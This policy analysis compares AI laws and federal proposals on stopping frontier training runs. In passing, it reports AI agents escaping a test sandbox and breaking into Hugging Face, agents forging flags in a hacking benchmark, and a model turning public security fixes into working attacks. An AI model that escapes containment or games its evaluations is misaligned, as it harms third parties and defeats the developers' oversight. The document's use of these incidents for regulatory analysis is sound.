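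NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, partly by measuring how long open models take to match closed ones. It warned that evidence of a model's danger might appear only after a developer had built or released it. Several measurements of the lag now exist, but government reviews still concentrate on closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's new voluntary framework provides for reviews of some closed models for hacking risk but apparently doesn't yet cover open ones.

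A training rule that applied only to closed models would also encourage developers to escape it by promising to publish their weights, and publishing them would make misuse harder to control. The rule would therefore have to cover frontier training runs regardless of how the developer planned to release the model.

A limit can delay attackers and still leave defenders less time to prepare. Suppose a closed model with a new hacking skill would arrive in January and an open one with the same skill in May. Security teams with access to the closed model would have four months to repair flaws before attackers could run an equivalent without safeguards. If a rule holds the closed model until mid-February, criminals with ordinary accounts have to wait six weeks longer, but if the open model still arrives in May, the security teams' head start shrinks to about two and a half months. If the open model's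 developers rely on copying the closed one, their model will be late too, and defenders will keep more of their head start. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese developers rely on American models most heavily for coding, the skill closest to hacking, so a limit would probably delay their models somewhat.

Defenders then have to use the time that a delay gives them. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Delivering fixes faster would prevent such attacks, but delaying a more capable closed model would not. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models are much cheaper to run than the older closed models they match, and that the AI Security Institute warns defenders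 to expect less time to prepare.

Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, calls that overstated, saying a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

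A four-month delay is long enough to fix flaws in a browser, but not to prepare a health system for an engineered virus. Delay therefore seems to help least against the threats where one successful attack could do the most damage. In biology, requiring developers to filter their training data is probably more useful than delay, though an open-weight developer abroad could skip the filtering.

### Delayed benefits and concentrated power

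Delaying a model also delays its benefits to the rest of society. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives a year. If each year's benefit arrives six weeks late, about 11,500 people die who would otherwise have been saved. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed 10 million people by more than about 0.12 percentage points. Both starting figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones to replace them. The delay might cause fewer deaths if new medicines would have had to wait for clinical trials anyway.

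Regulators may easily overlook this kind of harm. If a training rule makes a treatment arrive six weeks too late for a patient to recover, the patient will probably never know that the rule was responsible, while an official who approves a dangerous model can expect an inquiry. Switching off a model that people already use causes much more obvious disruption. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) recounts how US government action took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. A condition on training would not interrupt people's work in this way, because they would not yet depend on the model.

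Scientists who use frontier companies' models would have to wait for better ones, even if the rule exempted their universities. NTIA counts wider participation by researchers with few resources among the benefits of open models, and a rule that also covered open models would put some of that participation at risk.

A licence that few companies could obtain would concentrate power in the way Howard fears, but the cost of training already keeps most companies out. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and a compliance bill of $50 million would not deter a newcomer that could raise even a tenth of that. A fixed number of licences would concentrate power much more than a condition that any company can meet, because once the licences were taken, no other company could enter, however much it spent or however careful it was.

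The regulator would gain power too. Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. One limit on that power, according to Hot Air's summary of the proposal, is that the government could block training only through a defined administrative process. Such a process would need a deadline as well as a right of appeal, since never getting an answer has the same effect on a company as a refusal.

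## Laws in force and governments that have not legislated

The European Union, China, South Korea and some American states have laws that cover the most capable AI models, but nearly all the duties in these laws apply when a model is released. The European Union comes closest to setting a condition on training, through a code of practice that companies may decline to sign. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill with firmer conditions, but the governor vetoed it.

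### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to companies that provide a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which roughly means one as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The rules apply unless the Commission accepts the argument. The Act also covers companies based outside the EU if they place models on the EU market.

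The European Commission's *Article 52* text requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold or it becomes known that the model will reach it. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the two weeks can start before training does, as PPC Land reported from the Commission's guidelines. The imaginary company's 49-billion-parameter model crosses the threshold only during RL, which brings its total to about 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the company decides on both stages in January, it must notify the Commission that month. If it decides on the RL run only in May, the two weeks start in May. The company does not have to wait for a reply before training in either case.

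Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from their development, sale or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The European Commission's *Article 53* text requires providers of all general-purpose models to keep records of how they trained and tested them and to publish a summary of the training data. A company could already be keeping those records and securing its servers when a training run begins, but the Act sets no test that it must pass first.

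### What the Code of Practice asks during development

The Act does not specify how to assess and reduce a systemic risk. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers this in detail. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, though signing is not conclusive proof.

A signatory to the code writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers, usually by what the model can do, and describes the safeguards required at each tier. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory also forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. Every signatory must consider risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks, so malicious use is central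 to the code.

During development, the signatory runs quick evaluations at "trigger points" of its own choosing. It might set one for each time training compute doubles, another for the end of pretraining and a third for when staff get access. If a result is worrying, it carries out a deeper assessment. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed some ability or attackers get around a safeguard. Under Measure 4.2 of the code, signatories "will only proceed with the development" of a model if they find its systemic risks acceptable. If they foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before they continue.

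On its face, this is a condition on training that covers misuse, but it is much weaker than a licence because the company writes the criteria and applies them to itself. The main check is that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy of the framework and can dispute the reasoning. But the company has four weeks after notification to confirm the framework and another five business days to send it, so the imaginary company could be a month into pretraining before an official read its plan. It has until it places the model on the market to complete its full risk assessment and report to the AI Office.

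The code is stricter about theft. Signatories must protect a model from insiders and outsiders throughout its lifecycle, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. They can phase in the protections as the model becomes more capable, and a model inferior to one that anyone can download is exempt. This closely resembles the compromise of securing the weights first and testing for misuse later.

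Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list of signatories. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### Whether the Act covers an unreleased model

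The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* finds the same exclusion in the Act's article on scope. Read alone, this exclusion would put the whole period from January to September outside the Commission's authority.

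Other parts of the law suggest that duties can begin before a model's release. Companies must report a model that *will* cross the threshold, which would make little sense if they could have no duties before release. The Commission's guidelines, quoted by PPC Land, also treat a model's lifecycle as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run". One way to reconcile these provisions with the others is that a company that intends to sell a model in Europe must manage its risks from the beginning, while a company that never sells it there has no such duty. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

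The Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include internal use that is essential to a service for other people or affects the rights of people in the EU. If the imaginary company's staff used the new model in August to handle European customers' complaints, the full duties would probably apply then, two months before the public release, but probably not if staff used it only for research.

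Whether the Act covers unreleased models is now in dispute, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage in its break-in at Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts think the Act does not apply to such incidents, since it exempts testing before a model reaches the market unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* cites a Commission official who said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. On that view, the law would reach an unreleased model only after containment had failed, which is too late for a rule meant to prevent that failure. It would also not apply to stolen weights until the thief or a buyer caused harm in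 Europe.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate models before their release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with its documentation duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. The article does not mention stopping a training run. The Commission might argue that a pause is a way to reduce a risk, but it can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, and that requires a model to evaluate.

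Under the article, a provider may also volunteer commitments during a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make them binding. If OpenAI had offered in such a dialogue to keep its largest RL run on hold until its sandboxes passed a test, the Commission could have made that self-imposed pause legally binding, though only with the company's consent.

So far the Commission has asked questions. It first wrote to the largest companies about their use of outside testers and their monitoring of models on the market. On 6 November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which took place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some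 cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If the Commission learns of an escape from the press, it is too late to stop the run while it is going wrong.

### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. They expressly exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, so a company can train a model of any size for internal use without being covered.

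A company that launches a public service in China must have trained its model on lawfully obtained data, used lawfully obtained models, respected intellectual property, and obtained consent for any personal data. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing with the authorities. Regulators expect both before a public launch, so the system works much like a licence to release. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads enforcement with several other agencies. They can warn a company, order it to correct a fault or suspend its service, and impose the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws.

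A technical standard issued in 2024 to support the measures shows what officials look for. The developer samples each source of training data and rejects the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. It then tests the finished model with at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. As a definition of "strong" safeguards, this usefully limits needless refusals as well as harmful answers. But the standard requires only a fixed minimum number of questions and does not require experts to spend hours looking for a jailbreak. It mostly covers political content, discrimination and infringement of people's rights, with comparatively little on weapons or hacking.

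Later Chinese rules have also focused on services. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state in general terms to better monitoring of AI risks and more safety supervision. It sets no condition for starting a training run.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its threshold for the most capable systems is higher than the EU's. The government's decree sets it at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of cumulative training compute and adds further criteria. An operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's lifecycle, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These duties would not apply to the imaginary company's model, which is at about a ninth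 of the threshold.

"Throughout the lifecycle" seems to include training, but the Act places its duties on businesses and defines a developer as one that develops AI *and provides it*. A company with no customers for a model could therefore argue that the duties had not begun. If the ministry finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it. In principle, the violation might be conducting a training run without assessing its risks, though nothing in the Act's wording shows that legislators considered this.

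South Korea's maximum fine for disobeying an order is 30 million won (around $20,000), which is too small to deter a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Reputation and the wish to keep doing business in the country probably matter more.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was the clearest attempt so far to impose duties on developers before they train a model. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. It covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million, and some expensive modifications of those models. It applied only to very large developers, whether or not they planned to sell the model.

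Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes the central phrase: the developer had to comply "before beginning to initially train a covered model". By then the developer needed:

- security strong enough to prevent theft and misuse of the model, given the risks;
- the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly;
- a written safety and security protocol, with a senior person responsible for it.

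The bill's definition of a full shutdown included stopping the training of a model, although news reports called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch" and usually described it as a way to turn off a model that had gone wrong. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and give the attorney general access to the full version.

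A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially help to cause a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for other purposes. From 2026, the developer would also have needed a yearly audit by an outside auditor.

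This division matches what a developer can show at each stage, since SB 1047 did not require refusals or classifiers until there was a model to test. The second deadline fell before extensive internal use rather than before public release, so the hypothetical company would have had to finish its assessment by August.

SB 1047 would have let a developer that thought it had complied start training without a licence or any other approval, though the attorney general could sue afterwards. For a violation that caused death, injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, the only part of the bill that could have halted a training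 run against a company's will. An early draft would also have created a state agency to oversee developers and allowed penalties before any harm occurred. Wiener dropped or softened these provisions in August 2024, partly in response to Anthropic.

### The arguments over SB 1047 and the veto

Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, considered SB 1047 a modest minimum. Leading companies had already promised governments that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, and the bill would have made the careless ones keep that promise. Its standard of reasonable care was also familiar, since courts already apply it in negligence cases. Anthropic had criticised the early draft but concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

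OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should set rules on national security risks, since separate state laws would slow innovation and push talent out of California. Wiener replied that the bill covered anyone who did business in the state, so moving away would not help. Other critics, such as the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, objected that a developer could be liable for what others did with its model, which would discourage companies from publishing weights they could not later control. This objection is serious for open models but much weaker for closed ones, because their developers choose their customers and can cut them off.

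The critics' objection that the bill was vague was stronger. Under terms like "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk", a company would have had to find out in court, after an accident, whether its safeguards were good enough. The bill's defenders could answer that a detailed list of measures would soon have been out of date.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Hill reported his view that a law about the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large systems even for basic tasks, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings or for critical decisions. Michigan Public (2024) reported his concern that strict rules would burden California's companies in a global race.

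Newsom's point about small models is correct, since training compute is an imperfect guide to danger, but it is a reason to cover more models or adjust the threshold. The veto left the large models uncovered too. His point about risky settings suits a model that makes medical or lending decisions, but not theft, because a thief can take the weights before anyone has chosen a setting and then decide where to use them. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), three groups that backed the bill called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world, noting that 32 of the 50 leading AI companies on a Forbes list were in California.

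According to Crowell's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024), Newsom vetoed the bill but promised to work with legislators and outside experts on rules with a better empirical basis.

### What replaced it

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also by Wiener. It has been in force since 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts reinforcement learning and other later training towards it, which the common formula for pretraining does not. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

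SB 53 sets no requirements that a developer must meet before a particular training run. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures the weights of unreleased models and handles danger from internal use. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a report on the model that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal-use risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

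The provision most relevant to a limit on training requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If the framework promises that the company will stop a run when a model reaches a certain hacking ability, the company breaks the law if it continues. This gives a voluntary promise some legal force, but the company can still change it and must publish any significant change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A law of this kind would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause in February 2026, which the company did openly and with an explanation. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

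Illinois and New York have also taken up the subject, in SB 315 and the RAISE Act respectively. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the law on condition that the legislature bring it much closer to California's SB 53. The agreed version requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The developers' duties start on 1 January 2027. Congress could still override state laws like these.

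Between 2024 and 2026, American states moved from telling developers what they must have in place to requiring them to disclose what they do. Disclosure rules are easier to comply with and less likely to go badly wrong. They would have given California better information about the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June 2026, if those warnings had counted as reportable incidents, but no power to make the company stop the run.

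### Britain, Japan and India

The British government has changed its mind about legislation more than once. In early 2024 Conservative ministers accepted that the most powerful models would eventually need binding rules, but thought that rules made too soon might miss the real risks, go out of date quickly and stifle innovation. Labour won that year's election with a promise to act sooner. The UK government later repeated, in a response on the cyber security of AI, that it would place "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems".

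By September 2026 the British government had not introduced a bill to regulate frontier models. That month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. British officials know an unusual amount about frontier models but have no legal means of acting on that knowledge. The AI Security Institute tests models because companies agree to it, and it can't order a developer to delay a release or a training run.

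Japan passed a law in May 2025 to promote AI. The government said it was concerned that Japan had fallen behind other countries in developing and using AI, and that many citizens were uneasy about the technology. The Act sets up a headquarters under the prime minister and asks businesses to cooperate with official policy. Where AI harms people's rights or interests, the government can investigate and offer guidance. The Act contains no fines, and ministers rely on existing criminal, privacy and copyright law to deal with misuse. Those laws can punish a fraudster who uses a model, but they offer little recourse against a foreign thief who has copied one.

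India considers a separate AI law unnecessary for now. Its AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, list "innovation over restraint" among their principles and propose to use existing laws, filling gaps as they appear. India had briefly tried a stricter approach. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry advised companies to get explicit government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested models to Indian users. This limited release, not training, and officials had not said how they would judge applications. Start-ups and investors objected, and two weeks later the ministry replaced the advice with a version that asked for warning labels instead.

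Britain, Japan and India host few, if any, of the companies that train the largest closed models, so a condition on training would bind almost nobody there. They could still require safeguards during training for any model sold to their citizens, as the EU partly does, but a middle-sized market acting alone might get the model later than others.

### Which laws can stop a training run

Courts can sometimes halt a dangerous activity under general law, and California is seeking an injunction in its suit against OpenAI. Laws written for AI either do not include a power to stop a training run or include one that has not been tested.

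| Law or code | Due before or during training | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Can it stop a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notification at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP; security and risk management, though their reach before release is in dispute | European Commission; 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No express power; a company's offer to pause can become binding |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluations at trigger points; development only if the company finds the risk acceptable | Voluntary; the Commission enforces the Act behind it | Only by the company's own judgement |
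| China's 2023 measures | Lawful training data, if the company later offers a public service | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies; suspension of the service and penalties under other laws | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Risk management throughout the lifecycle above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Ministry of Science and ICT; 30 million won | Possibly, by an order to stop a violation; untested |
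| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Security, shutdown ability and a written protocol before training | Attorney general; 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | It could have, by injunction |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that the company must follow | Attorney general; $1 million per violation | Only if the company's framework promises a halt |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A published framework | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million | No express power |
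| Britain, Japan and India | Nothing specific to frontier training | None | No |

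## United States federal proposals and the White House's position

American companies briefly had to report their largest training runs to the federal government. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, used a Cold War law on industrial production to require reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to disclose which runs they were planning or conducting, how they protected the weights from theft, and how the models performed in red-teaming. The order gave officials no power to refuse a run. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

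No federal law has replaced it. Members of Congress and AI companies have since proposed measures ranging from mandatory tests before release to a pause in development. The proposals that would regulate training most extensively date from the second half of 2026.

### Tests before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the government to test models before companies sell them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Every developer whose systems use more than a set amount of computing would have to take part. Choosing this department makes some sense, because its laboratories design nuclear weapons and can test for knowledge that a private company isn't allowed to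 hold.

Under this bill, the imaginary company would have to submit its model for testing before October, but could train it and let staff use it without any test until then.

Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act also focuses on testing, through a process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the bill would also prohibit software designed to bypass AI safety controls. Few other federal proposals address jailbreaks so directly. The prohibition would need an exemption for testers, who use much the same software to find weaknesses.

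### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It grew out of a draft they circulated in June 2026 as the Great American AI Act. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

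The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts reinforcement learning towards the total. The imaginary company's model is too small to be covered, but if the company used ten times as much computing at each stage, the model would cross the threshold in late June, partway through reinforcement learning.

The bill's heavier duties depend on a company's finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Because the lower tier requires so little revenue, it would cover a well-funded newcomer soon after its first sales, but not a developer that has yet to sell anything.

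Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, as they already must in California. The main difference is that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could not comply by promising very little. Each year, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company would check whether it had followed its framework.

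Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private firm that the Under Secretary licenses. This firm could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

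That is a lenient legal definition of "strong" safeguards. Suppose a firm expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will cause $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, less than the expected benefits, so the model passes. The result also depends on a forecast of the benefits, which a safety auditor has no special ability to make and the developer has an incentive to exaggerate.

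The definition of catastrophic risk covers both misuse and loss of control. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
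- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form from sources other than foundation models. This avoids a problem with marginal risk, because a company apparently could not excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same dangerous answers.

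### The power to stop development

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the part most relevant to a limit on training, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A verification firm that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. That chance could be skipped if the danger was too close. Suppose the company receives a provisional order on 1 July. It has until 11 July to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. The company gets a decision within 30 days. The provisional order lapses by 15 August unless the Secretary has issued a final one, which lasts 90 days. Training could therefore stop until 13 November,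 or longer if the Secretary made a new finding. Each day of disobedience could cost the company $10 million, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could face up to ten years in prison.

An order would also cover later versions of the model and, by default, new models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so the company could not avoid the order by distilling the suspended model into a smaller one.

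The Secretary's power to stop this company in February is less certain. The bill defines a frontier model as one that *was* trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the company doesn't reach that until late June. But the bill's definition of a developer includes a company that has only begun such a run, which suggests that the sponsors wanted to cover runs in progress.

The Secretary could base a restriction on missing safeguards. For example, an order might forbid a company from doing further RL until it had encrypted its weights and isolated its test environments. But the government would have to show that the danger was present or impending. Under the rule this report considers, the company would instead have to show that its safeguards were strong, and it would have to wait if neither side could prove its case.

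*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, concludes that the government would see a great deal but could act only on large events. Under its interpretation, any model that breaks out of its test sandbox has escaped its developer's control, and the developer would have to report this even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face. It is much harder to argue that agents forging flags in a hacking benchmark threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in property, the threshold for action, so the Secretary might have learned of the problem without being able to stop the run.

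### Objections, state law and the revision

AI safety groups favoured the bill, but objections began while it was still a draft. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, said that its aggressive audits and data-sharing could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The introduced version partly addresses his concern by requiring verification firms to submit their reports securely and exempting those reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the firms can still see everything.

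The bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside assessment or report incidents. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. The bill would also bar states from requiring outside certification before training. A court would have to decide whether a state could still require secure weights before training, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. Such a requirement might survive because it involves neither disclosure nor an outside assessor.

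OpenAI argued against SB 1047 on the grounds that rules on national security risks should be federal, which is also an argument for overriding state laws. The danger is that Congress might pass a weak law and leave the states unable to strengthen it. Trahan apparently now shares that concern. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her revised version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

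### Anthropic's draft bill

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require large developers to test models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The harms that could justify government action are also almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act: more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control.

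The drafts differ over who can stop a company and when. Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department block a model's release or use only if it persuades a federal judge in Washington, and would forbid every other federal agency to suspend a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and the company goes to court afterwards. Requiring a judge's approval protects a company from a mistaken or vindictive official, but a hearing takes time, and even a day could be too long if AI agents are already inside somebody else's network. As Baker Botts describes it, Anthropic's draft does not provide for halting training.

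Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, points to a wide gap between this draft and what Anthropic's leaders say in public. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Dario Amodei wanted mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Bullock notes that the October draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported. In a statement reproduced by Common Dreams, he rejects the explanation that the company meant to make a strong proposal and wrote a weak one by mistake. He says he will change his mind if Anthropic puts serious resources behind a bill that matches Amodei's essays.

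### Amodei's five principles

The essay that Bullock was answering appeared on 30 November 2026, when Amodei also announced the delay in Anthropic's own pretraining. Amodei calls his proposals an early outline of possible legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles:

1. A developer must assess a frontier model's risks when it starts to train the model, when it starts to use it internally and when it releases it. It must also disclose serious incidents.
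2. A public body, or a third party that the government approves, must test models and audit developers. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities may block its release, its internal use or its training by a defined procedure.
3. Developers must admit independent evaluators with access close to an employee's.
4. A much more capable new model must wait about 60 to 90 days before it helps improve its successors, and the regulator may extend the wait.
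5. A model that reaches a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security. If it doesn't, the authorities may block its training or deployment.

The standards tied to capability come closest to the rule this report considers. A legislature could make resistance to jailbreaks one of them and secure model weights another. Regulators would only have to show that the company had missed the standard, not that a disaster was near, which makes this power much easier to use than an emergency order. The power would mostly apply during a training run, while regulators would use the risk assessment at the start to check the company's forecast and its security.

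The waiting period concerns control and has little to do with misuse. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If the imaginary company finished RL on 31 July, its staff could use the model for ordinary work in August, but they could not use it to make the next model more capable until 29 September at the earliest, or 29 October under the longer wait. In the meantime, they could keep working on the next model with older models. How much time the rule would gain depends on how much better the new model is at research than the one it replaces.

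Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the wait is too short. He says nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is today. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, object to judging models case by case at all. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a strong argument against treating a passed test as proof of safety, but a weaker one against requirements that don't depend on predicting a model's danger, such as securing its weights.

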